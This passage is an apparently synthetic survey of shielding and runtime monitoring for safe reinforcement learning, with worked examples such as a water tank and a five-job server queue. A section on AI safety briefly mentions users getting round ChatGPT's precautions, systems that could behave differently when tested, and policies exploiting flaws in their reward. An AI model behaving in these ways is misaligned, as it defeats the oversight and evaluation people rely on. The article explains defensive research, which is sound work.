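# Shielding and Runtime Monitors for Safe Reinforcement Learning, from Robots and Games to Networks and Computer Systems

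## What a shield is and where the idea comes from

Shielding is a method for keeping a learned controller safe while it runs. The controller, usually a neural network trained by trial and error, picks the actions. A separate component, the shield, checks each action against a written safety requirement and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically that a circuit or program behaves as required. Researchers first put shields on learned controllers in computer games, and later in robots and cars. Some now apply them to systems control, the automatic decisions that keep computing and infrastructure running, such as scheduling, routing, scaling and cooling.

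### Trial and error, and the trouble with penalties

The training method, reinforcement learning, can be explained with a hot water tank. The example comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018), which presented some of the first shields for learned policies. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. A valve lets water in and a heater keeps it warm. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but nobody knows the exact relationship, so an engineer can't write down the most energy-efficient way to work the valve. A program can still find it by opening and closing the valve many times and recording the energy used.

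The tank's state at any moment consists of the water level, the position of the valve, and the seconds since the valve last moved. Opening or closing the valve is an action. After each action the program receives a number, the reward, which here is higher when the heater has used less energy. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many rounds to raise the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the goal is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The standard mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the states, the actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

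The program does not know those probabilities at the start, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) calls the trade-off between exploring and exploiting what the program has already learned a key problem of the field, because it is hard to tell when the program has enough data to stop exploring. In the tank example, a program that explores will sooner or later open the valve when the tank is nearly full.

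The obvious remedy, subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the tank overflows, cannot prevent the accident during training because the penalty comes after it. The program has to flood the floor, probably several times, before the penalty has much effect on the policy.

After training, the problem is that a policy that maximises reward will risk a penalty whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose keeping the tank nearly full adds one unit of reward per hour and an overflow subtracts 100. The best policy then takes the risk whenever the chance of an overflow is below one in a hundred per hour. Raising the penalty to 10,000 lowers that threshold to one in ten thousand, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

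That calculation assumes a correct reward and a perfectly trained policy, but either assumption may be wrong. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a hand-written reward may omit some detail, which the policy then exploits, and that even with a correct reward, a trained policy can fail in states unlike those it met in training. They add that a policy may learn to act safely but ignore the task, though this is more a failure of usefulness than of safety. Alshiekh and colleagues found that even if their shield intercepts every unsafe choice during training and the program is punished for each one, there is no guarantee that the final policy will stop making those choices. The shield therefore has to stay on after training.

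### Price, budget or barrier

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, divides safe reinforcement learning into three families: changing the reward, adding a separate cost constraint, and shielding.

The cost-constraint family uses a constrained MDP, in which each action has a cost c as well as a reward r. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward J(π) among those whose expected total cost J_c(π) does not exceed a limit d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual method, which trains the policy on a penalised reward, r − λc, raising the weight λ when the measured cost exceeds d and lowering it when the cost is below d. The engineer can therefore set a limit in meaningful units and does not have to guess how many points an overflow is worth.

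A limit on expected cost can still allow some runs to fail. If the cost is 1 for a run that ends in an overflow and 0 otherwise, a policy that floods the floor in one run out of a hundred has an expected cost of 0.01 and meets a limit of 0.01. That is acceptable for some machines but not for others. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where exceeding the torque limit even once can do irreversible damage. A limit that must hold at every step is stricter, and they note that engineers often enforce it with a mechanism outside the learning algorithm, such as a safety filter. A shield is a mechanism of this kind.

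Reward shaping and cost constraints have one advantage over shields: they need no model of the system, because the policy learns the safety rules from experience, including accidents. A shield with a guarantee needs a model that covers all of the system's safety-relevant behavior. Krasowski and colleagues state that provably safe reinforcement learning is not applicable where no such model exists. They sort safe reinforcement learning methods by strength of guarantee: soft constraints, which give no formal guarantee; probabilistic guarantees, which allow an occasional unsafe action; and hard guarantees, which hold throughout training and use. Shields can provide either probabilistic or hard guarantees.

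### What a shield checks and what it does about it

Most shields enforce safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up in finite time. "The level never falls below one litre" is a safety property, and so is "once the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The tank will eventually be full" is not, because a tank that hasn't filled yet might still fill later.

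A runtime monitor observes a running system and detects violations of a stated property. A monitor on the tank can report an overflow or stop the program, but only once the overflow has begun. A shield is a runtime monitor that can also enforce the property by intervening before a violation occurs.

To step in early enough, a shield has to look ahead. In the tank example, an open valve must stay open for three seconds to limit wear, up to two litres per second may flow in, and possibly nothing flows out. Opening the valve can therefore add six litres that no later action can prevent. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, although a level of 94 litres is itself acceptable. The safe set contains the states from which some choice of actions keeps the system safe from then on. Game theorists call it the winning region, because one way to compute it is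 to solve a game against a hostile environment. The shield must keep the system inside this set, and it is called permissive if it blocks no more than safety requires.

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, while a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both in the longer 2017 version of their paper, under the names "preemptive" and "post-posed" shielding. The choice between them depends partly on the learning algorithm. A pre-shield leaves the final decision to the policy, but the algorithm must be able to restrict its choices to the permitted list, and not all algorithms can. A post-shield works with almost any algorithm, but it can distort learning if the algorithm credits a reward to the action it proposed when the reward came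 from the shield's replacement.

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of correcting an action:

- **Masking** removes the unsafe actions from the menu, so the policy can only choose safe ones. This is what a pre-shield does.
- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it. The substitute may be a random safe action or the output of a fallback policy, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the monitor finds danger.
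- **Projection** replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one. If the policy asks for a steering angle of 30 degrees and the largest safe angle is 22, the car steers 22.

Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and no useful one exists between "open" and "closed". Masking needs the whole set of safe actions at every step. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that a fallback controller is the only feasible option when decisions come too fast for the shield to compute that set.

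### From factory supervisors to neural networks

The idea of letting one controller veto another's actions is older than deep learning. In 1987 Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham published a theory of supervisory control for processes that move in discrete steps, such as a production line. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats shielding as a case of that theory, in which a high-level controller (the shield) can disable some actions of a lower-level controller (the learned policy).

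The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", runs two complete controllers side by side and switches between them. One is a high-performance controller that is not fully trusted, and the other is a high-assurance controller that is simple enough to verify. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a general technique for keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. It can even be used to sort a list. A fast, unproven program sorts the list first, and if a check finds the result out of order or incomplete, a slow, proven method sorts it again, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does. Simplex hands over control as a whole, while a shield in the strict sense corrects single actions, but much of the later work on computer systems is closer to Simplex.

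The word "shield" in this sense comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed circuits that are too complex to verify or whose supplier does not share the source code. Earlier methods for enforcing rules on running programs halted the program at the first violation, inserted or suppressed actions, or held actions in a buffer until they had proved harmless. None of these suits a traffic light, which must show a signal at every moment and cannot delay it until later events are known.

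Their worked example is a traffic light controller for a crossing between a highway and a farm road. However complex the controller is, three rules must hold. The two roads never both have green, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. A circuit that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three rules, so Bloem and colleagues require two properties of a shield. Correctness means that the rules hold whatever the controller does, and minimum interference means that the shield changes the controller's output only when it must and as little as possible. Their method builds the shield automatically from the rules alone. The 2015 work does not concern learning, but the method was easy to carry over because it does not require analysing the controller, and nobody can fully analyse a neural network.

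Bloem and Bettina Könighofer also co-wrote the 2018 paper with the water tank. Its main addition is a model of the environment. The rules for a traffic light refer only to its own inputs and outputs, but a shield for a tank or a car also has to account for what the system's actions can lead to. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore build the shield from the safety requirement and an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment that must allow for everything the real one can do. They prove that the shield is correct and minimally interfering in every environment that fits the abstraction, whichever learning algorithm is used. The proof does not apply if the real environment can do something the abstraction doesn't allow for.

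*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), presented at the same 2018 conference, addresses that case. Formal verification gives confidence, Fulton and Platzer write, "but only if reality matches the verified model", and even the best models are incomplete. As long as a runtime monitor finds the observations consistent with the model, their method, justified speculative control, lets the learning program choose only among actions proven safe. When the monitor detects a mismatch, the program stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to learn how to return to states the model covers. Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple model of adaptive cruise control. This fallback is sensible, but it is weaker than the original guarantee because outside the model the program is again learning by trial and error.

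### Why AI safety researchers take an interest

Shields are attractive for AI safety because their guarantee rests on a model and a specification, which people can read and dispute, rather than on what the policy has learned, which is spread over a very large number of network weights. Testing has no such basis. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. They also worry that a system could detect when it is being tested and behave differently afterwards. If a shield's model is correct, its guarantee does not depend on whether the policy is honest, well trained or unchanged since yesterday, because the shield checks only the policy's actions.

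Dalrymple and colleagues extend this idea to AI in general. Their "guaranteed safe" system has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof, or a sound bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The AI itself can be built in any way. The proposal covers checks both before and during deployment, and its runtime part looks much like Simplex. A monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. If it finds them, a trusted backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state, because some controllers, such as a moving car's, can't simply be switched off. The paper also lists running a data centre as an application, with contracts, security and legal limits on computing power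 as the specification, but it describes this in only a few lines and reports no experiment.

A natural objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand, this bound drops to about 37 percent after a thousand steps, which a controller acting once a second takes in about seventeen minutes. Their second reply is that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but people can't necessarily audit an accurate model, and they concede that accuracy and auditability may conflict where human behaviour is involved. Their third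 reply, which seems the strongest, is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least puts them in writing.

Specifications raise a similar difficulty. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" has no agreed formal meaning, and a rough proxy for harm tends to fail once a capable system optimises against it. But Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing specifications as routine for robots, drones and other physical controllers. Shields therefore already work largely in settings where the hardest parts of the proposal are easy, and their success there is only modest evidence that the proposal would work for general-purpose AI.

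The proposal's main institutional test has been Safeguarded AI, a programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. It aimed partly to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". The programme later cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because, as Dalrymple explained in an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general frontier models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the needed abilities. It also widened its scope from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance in general, including software and hardware verification.

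Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, moves the £18 million once meant for machine learning into tools that let AI agents write and check formal proofs. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and puts cybersecurity first among the applications. The runtime approach still has a role, though a smaller one. For physical systems such as energy networks, the results Ammann hopes to see before the programme ends in late 2027 still include a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, certified together.

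## Proofs for the worst case: computing a shield as a game

The strictest kind of shield guarantees that no violation happens, whatever the policy proposes and however the environment behaves. To compute the shield's safe set, the designer treats everything outside the controller, such as arriving jobs, weather or other machines, as an opponent trying to cause a violation.

### From a sentence to a game

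A program can't check a requirement written in English, so the designer first translates it into a formal language, usually linear temporal logic. This logic adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", X means "at the next step" and F means "eventually". For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues write the limits on the level as G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). They write the rule that a newly opened valve stays open as G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)). This means that if the valve is closed now and open at the next step, it must also be open at the two steps after that.

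A standard algorithm turns such a formula into a safety automaton, a state machine that reads a run step by step and stores only what it needs to detect whether the run has broken the rule. If it has, the automaton enters an error state and stays there. The level limits need no memory, because the current level is enough to show whether they are broken. The valve rules need six states, because the automaton must track whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one second, two seconds, or three or more.

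The designer also needs a model that lists, for each state and action, everything that could happen next. If the designer starts with an MDP, they delete the probabilities and keep the possible outcomes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this step as turning the MDP into a two-player game, in which the controller picks an action and the environment player then picks one of that action's possible outcomes. The environment player wins if the play ever reaches an error state; otherwise the controller wins.

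Each state of the game pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the model. For the tank, six automaton states and a hundred one-litre bands of water level give 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues add an error state and a "paradise" state, for a total of 602. The game enters the paradise state when the environment does something the model rules out, and from there the controller always wins. The guarantee therefore covers only environments that fit the model.

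### Working backwards from failure

A state is dangerous if the environment player can force a violation from it, whatever the controller does. The algorithm finds these states by starting at the violations and working backwards:

1. Put every error state in the dangerous set.
2. In each remaining state, delete every action that has at least one possible outcome in the dangerous set.
3. If a state has no actions left, add it to the dangerous set.
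4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The states that remain at the end form the safe set, and the shield permits exactly the actions that remain in them. This end point is called a fixpoint because another round would change nothing. The procedure must reach one because the dangerous set only grows and the number of states is finite.

A faster version of the algorithm keeps a list of newly dangerous states and checks only the transitions that lead into them, instead of rescanning every state in every round. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) use such a version in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* and show that it terminates because it can remove each action only once from each place where the action is available. The algorithm therefore handles each transition only a fixed number of times, and its running time is linear in the size of the game graph. The shields of Alshiekh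 and colleagues took less than a second to compute for the water tank and less than seven seconds for a small version of Pac-Man.

### A queue with room for five

For a small server, the whole computation fits on a page. The server's queue holds at most five jobs. Its speed v is 0, 1, 2 or 3 jobs per step, and the policy can change the speed by at most one per step. Zero, one or two new jobs then arrive. If q jobs are waiting and the new speed is v′, the next queue length is q′ = max(0, q + arrivals − v′). The requirement is G(q ≤ 5), meaning that q must never exceed 5.

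There are 6 × 4 = 24 states (q, v) without an overflow. The environment player's best move is always to send two jobs, because a longer queue never helps the controller.

In the first round, the dangerous set contains only the overflows. At (5,0), the queue is full and the server can reach at most speed 1, so even speeding up can leave 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 jobs. Staying idle can also overflow, so the round adds (5,0) to the set. It adds no other state, because speeding up at (4,0) leaves at most five jobs, and at (5,1) the server can go to speed 2, which clears as many jobs as can arrive. From speeds 2 and 3 it can do at least as well.

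In the second round, the algorithm looks for states in which every action might lead to an overflow or to (5,0). Only an action that sets the speed to 0 can lead to (5,0), and the server can always choose a higher speed instead. From (q,0) with q at most 4, speeding up leads to at most five jobs at speed 1, which is not dangerous. From speed 1, the server can go to speed 2, and then the queue can't grow. No other state becomes dangerous, so the algorithm has reached its fixpoint with 23 of the 24 states in the safe set.

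The round does delete some actions. In state (3,1), three jobs are waiting and the server is at speed 1. If the policy slows to speed 0 and two jobs arrive, the result is (5,0). The queue is full but hasn't overflowed, so a one-step check would permit the action. At the next step, however, the server can only reach speed 1, and if two more jobs arrive, the queue needs room for six. The shield blocks slowing down at (3,1) because nothing the policy does afterwards can rule out that overflow.

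For this queue the entire shield comes down to a minimum next speed for each queue length:

| Jobs waiting | Minimum next speed, one-step check | Minimum next speed, shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

The 23 safe states have 58 available state-action pairs, and the shield blocks seven of them. The one-step check blocks only five. It misses slowing down at (3,1) and staying idle at (3,0), which both leave the server at speed 0 with three jobs waiting.

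### Why blocking single actions is enough

The shield forbids actions based only on the current state, yet its guarantee covers the whole future. The proof is by induction. Every state in the safe set has at least one permitted action, because step 3 removes any state without one. Every outcome of a permitted action lies in the safe set, because step 2 deletes any action that could lead outside it. A system that starts in the safe set and takes only permitted actions therefore remains there after every step. Alshiekh and colleagues use the existence of a permitted action to show that the shield can't deadlock, meaning that it never leaves the policy without an action to choose.

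The same construction makes the shield permissive, meaning that it blocks an action only if one of the action's possible outcomes would let the environment player force a violation. No shield that allowed such an action could keep its guarantee. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by constructing another environment that fits everything observed so far, in which the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the policy does later. The blocked action may still be harmless in the actual environment, because the shield has to account for every environment the model allows.

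Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* how unusual it is for a purely local rule to give a global guarantee without interfering with any safe policy. They prove that no shield can do both once the requirement tolerates a small probability of failure.

### What the proof takes for granted

The queue's shield is correct if at most two jobs arrive per step. Suppose three arrive while the queue is full and the server is running at speed 2, which the shield permits. The queue then needs room for six jobs, so it overflows. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes at most two arrivals per step.

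The obvious repair is to allow up to three arrivals per step in the model. Running the algorithm again gives four dangerous states, (3,0), (4,0), (5,0) and (5,1). The drawback is that the shield now forces the server to run faster at shorter queue lengths. With up to four arrivals per step, no shield exists, because the queue can grow by one job per step even at top speed, so every state is dangerous. The result is the same whether four jobs arrive together every minute or once in ten years, because the game does not include how likely each arrival count is.

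Worst-case shields can be too cautious in this way. Heck and colleagues note that a classical shield may block most actions, since it rejects any action that could lead to a bad state with even a tiny probability. One remedy is to put probabilities back into the model and accept a small risk. Another keeps the worst-case analysis but narrows the assumption about arrivals, for example to at most one burst of four jobs in any ten steps and no more than two jobs in every other step. A shield then exists again, because a server that always runs at speed 3 recovers from a burst long before the next one can come. But the model must now count the steps since the last burst, which multiplies the number of states by about ten, and someone has to justify the assumption.

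The specification limits the guarantee too. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shield that can keep a vehicle out of every state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that the cameras classify an object correctly. Similarly, the queue's shield relies on the job counter, and will let the server go idle if the counter reads two when three jobs are waiting.

A system can also be outside the safe set because it started there or because the model was wrong. The proof doesn't cover this case, so the designer has to add a rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool whose pre-shield then permits only the least risky actions. For a server that restarts at (5,0), that means speeding up. The queue then overflows only if two jobs arrive, whereas one arrival is enough if the server stays idle.

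### Too many states

Computing the shield takes time linear in the number of transitions, but each new feature of the system multiplies the number of states. Ten copies of the 24-state server have 24¹⁰ joint states, or about 63 trillion. Ten separate shields avoid this problem if the servers share nothing, but not if they share a power supply or a pool of memory. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods handle environments with billions of states, and adds that real applications may need far more.

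The usual first step is to leave out of the model whatever doesn't affect safety. The price of electricity may matter a great deal to the policy but can't make the queue overflow, so the shield's model doesn't need it. Shields can therefore be feasible for systems whose best policy is far too hard to compute. The drawback is mostly the human work involved. Pranger and Könighofer say that finding such a reduced model depends on the problem and can take considerable effort, and that many machine-learning practitioners don't know the modelling languages. The user must also write a function that translates the policy's observations into states of the reduced model. They automate the modelling, but only for a family of small grid worlds whose rules the software already has. A mistake in deciding what to leave out can also void the guarantee without anyone noticing. For example, if the server slows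 down when the room is hot, temperature affects safety and the model must include it.

Cano and colleagues study requirements on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), because whether a car one metre from a wall is safe depends on how fast it is moving. Their models store recent positions rather than speeds. A limit on the k-th derivative of position needs k stored positions, and they prove that fewer are not enough in general. The running time can then grow as |S|ᵏ⁺¹ · |A|, where |S| is the number of positions and |A| the number of actions. With 100 positions and a limit on jerk (k = 3), that is 100 million times the number of actions.

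Their remedy is to solve the easy requirements first and discard every history that already fails them. On a grid of 541 by 121 positions, this pruning removed about 90 percent of the candidates and produced a shield in 24 seconds on a laptop, while the method without pruning exceeded the 60-second limit. But pruning does not improve the worst case. For a faster car with slightly looser limits on the same grid, nothing could be discarded early, and every method ran out of time.

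Another approach is to compute the shield while the system runs, and only for states that might come up soon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. A snake can turn only at crossings, so the shield analyses the choices at the next crossing while the snake is still in the corridor. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest case. For a similar multi-agent problem, an earlier method that computed everything in advance needed about six hours to look ten steps ahead. The two settings differ, so the comparison is only rough.

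The first tradeoff is that Könighofer and colleagues can't bound how long a computation will take, so the method suits only systems that can wait when the answer is late. A warehouse robot can stop at a junction, but a network switch can't wait when packets arrive every microsecond. Computation time also grows exponentially with the number of steps the method considers.

The shield also cannot detect dangers beyond its horizon. The one-step check on the queue is an online shield with a horizon of one, and it fails at (3,1). Two steps happen to be enough there, but we know this only from solving the full game, which the online method was supposed to avoid. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decisions, but acknowledge that the system may still reach a state with no good option.

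Abstraction merges similar states. Suppose the queue's model distinguishes only low (0 or 1 job), medium (2 or 3) and high (4 or 5) levels, which reduces it from 24 states to 12. To remain correct, the shield must assume the longest queue in each group, so it treats four jobs as if they were five. It therefore wrongly counts (4,0) as dangerous and forbids the server to go idle with two jobs waiting, which would be safe. The shield still guarantees safety, but it is less permissive. If the abstraction is coarse enough, the policy may not have enough freedom to do its task, and Könighofer and colleagues warn that an over-restrictive shield can keep a learning program from finding the best policy.

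All of this assumes that the shield has access to the full current state. If it has access to only part of the state, the computation must handle sets of possible states, which makes it even harder. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts and computes their shields in parallel. This is faster but requires a model that can be split this way.

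### Making something happen

The queue's shield lets the server stay idle with two jobs waiting. If no new jobs arrive, a policy could leave those two there forever without breaking any rule. The natural rule to add is "every request is eventually served", but this is a liveness property, which requires that something good happens at some point. It is not a safety property, for the same reason that "the tank will eventually be full" is not one.

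This leaves the shield without a criterion for when to intervene. For a safety property, the backward algorithm finds the last moment at which intervention still helps, but a waiting job has no such moment. If the shield forces the server to start now, the policy might have started it one step later anyway, but if the shield always waits one more step, it may wait forever.

Engineers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. "The server is never idle for more than ten steps in a row while jobs are waiting" is a safety property, and if the server takes jobs in order of arrival, this property ensures that each one gets its turn. The automaton needs a counter from 0 to 10, so the 24 states become at most 264, and the algorithm works as before. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the limit, and the policy can't wait an eleventh step even when it has a good reason to.

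A weaker approach keeps the goal attainable without forcing the system to reach it. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic in which the system must keep reaching certain goals as long as certain conditions in its environment keep recurring. Its shield blocks actions that could trap the system in a loop that never returns to one of its goals. A delivery drone with such a shield can't use up the battery it needs to reach its destination, but it may circle for as long as it has charge to spare. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that this kind of blocking is enough if the policy keeps trying every permitted action now and then, as many programs do while they explore, but a finished policy may have stopped exploring.

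In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) enforce progress by gradually changing the policy's probabilities. Their method first computes a template that lists three things: actions the system must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing if it keeps returning to states where they are available. At run time, a counter records how often the system could have chosen from such a group but did not. The shield adds γ times this count to the probability of each action in the group, where γ sets the strength of enforcement, and rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. It then removes any action whose probability is at or below a threshold θ.

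Suppose that, with one job waiting, a policy starts the server with probability 0.1 and leaves it idle with probability 0.9, and that γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After ten idle steps, the probability of starting is (0.1 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.55. In the unlikely event that the server is still idle after 170 steps, the probability of staying idle has dropped to 0.9/18 = 0.05, and the shield removes that option. With a smaller γ, the shield interferes less but takes longer to rule out idling. Anand and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of steps and any tolerance, however small, suitable settings ensure that the probability of each sequence of events compatible with the requirement falls by no more than that tolerance. The shield can therefore have very little effect on such sequences over any fixed period, but the progress it guarantees may then come much later.

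The computation also takes longer. General liveness requirements lead to parity games, in which each state is labeled with a number and the largest number that recurs forever determines the winner. Anand and colleagues give a running time of roughly |Q|ᵈ for |Q| states and labels up to d, whereas a safety game takes linear time. They demonstrated the method on a simulated robot in a grid world.

In the games so far, the players take turns. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) deals with games in which both players move at once, where only a randomised strategy can ensure progress. For example, a transmitter may have to find a free channel while a jammer picks one to block. If the transmitter uses a fixed pattern of channels, a jammer that follows the same pattern can block it forever, but a transmitter that gives each channel some chance will eventually get through.

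### Several agents

When a system has several learned policies, the direct solution is a central shield that monitors every agent and checks their joint action. The number of joint actions is the product of the numbers of actions available to each agent, so the game soon becomes too large. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) reports that synthesis of a central shield failed for more than two agents on its small grid maps. Its alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks of three by three cells, each with a shield for the agents inside it. Factored shielding handled four agents and prevented all collisions in the two-agent tests. According to *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), however, neighbouring shields don't share information, so they reject some safe moves at the borders between blocks,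 and agents get stuck.

A deeper problem with giving each agent its own shield is that the shields can together rule out the best safe action. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the joint choice (1,1) is unsafe, and (1,0) earns the most reward. The agents could be two servers on a circuit that can't carry both at full speed, where 1 means full speed. A central shield permits (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). With separate shields, each must forbid its own server from running at full speed, because the other server might do so at the same time. This leaves only (0,0), which is safe but earns less than (1,0). No better way of computing the shields can restore (1,0) as long as each shield assumes nothing about the other agent.

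The first server may run at full speed if the second server's shield guarantees that the second stays at choice 0. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) builds shields from such assumptions and guarantees, and gives a training method for agents whose dependencies run in only one direction. This restriction guards against circular reasoning. If each agent's guarantee held only because the other's did, both might fail together, and the proof would not rule that out.

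Adalat and colleagues do allow circular promises, because they check the whole set at once. Their version of the backward algorithm keeps a state in the safe set only if each agent can be given a list of permitted actions such that every combination of choices from those lists leads to another safe state. If the starting state remains in the set, the agents can act without communicating, provided that each can work out its own list from what it observes. In one of their test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner's shield lets it enter because the other two have promised to stay on their plates until it reaches the goal.

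In three of their six environments, the chosen safety requirement allowed no separate shields without such promises. Adalat and colleagues search a finite library of short formulas for promises that work before training, then let the learning program switch between the certified sets of promises from one episode to the next, based on the reward each set brings. Safety holds whichever set is active. The team of agents can reach its best safe performance only if the library contains a set of promises that permits it, and even then the researchers have no proof that the program will settle on that set.

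## Proofs with probabilities: limiting risk when some risk is unavoidable

The five-job queue has no worst-case shield if up to four jobs can arrive per step. But suppose the operator has measured the traffic and found that two jobs arrive in 99 percent of steps and four in the other 1 percent. A long series of bursts is possible but extremely unlikely. A shield can't rule out an overflow, but it may be able to keep the chance of one below a chosen limit.

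### The lowest achievable risk

A probabilistic shield keeps the probabilities that the worst-case method deletes. Its basic quantity is V_h(s), the lowest chance of reaching a bad state within h steps that any policy can achieve from state s. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes it by dynamic programming, which here means solving the problem for zero steps, then for one step, then for two, and so on:

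- If s is a bad state, V_h(s) = 1 for every h.
- If s is not a bad state, V₀(s) = 0.
- For h ≥ 1, the risk of action a is Q_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′.
- If s is not a bad state, V_h(s) is the smallest Q_h(s, a) among the available actions.

Q_h(s, a) is the chance of failure if the policy takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability is at most a threshold ε. The computing time is linear in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon h.

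Take the queue with three jobs waiting and the server at speed 1, and look two steps ahead:

| New speed | If four jobs arrive (1%) | If two jobs arrive (99%) | Risk over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Queue of 5, then a 1% risk | Queue of 3, then no risk | 0.01% |
| 1 | Overflow | Queue of 4, then a 1% risk | 1.99% |
| 0 | Overflow | Queue of 5, then certain overflow | 100% |

A threshold of 2 percent permits speeds 1 and 2, while a threshold of 1 percent forces the server to speed up.

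The horizon has to be finite here. Given unlimited time, enough bursts will eventually come in a row, so the chance of an overflow is 1 from every state, and any threshold below 1 would block every action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests setting the horizon to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time that a safety procedure needs. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows. Their shield for the game Pac-Man looked only ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts learned from observation. Ten steps were too few against three or four ghosts, which could encircle Pac-Man before the shield detected the danger. In the largest maze, the player never won a game during training, with or without the shield.

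A fixed threshold can also leave the policy with no permitted action. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. Their δ-shield permits action a if δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), where Q(s, a) is the action's risk, V(s) is the lowest risk available in state s, and δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 the shield permits only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it permits actions with up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 it permits every action. The policy can always take the safest action. But if the lowest risk is zero, the shield blocks every risky action for any δ above 0, however small the risk. Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which permits any action whose risk exceeds the lowest by no more than δ.

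A softer method blocks few actions outright. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the original policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, with safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the corrected policy chooses the safer one about 64 percent of the time. In any given state, the corrected policy is at least as safe as the original, but the method sets no limit on how unsafe it can still be.

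### Why a limit on each step doesn't limit the total

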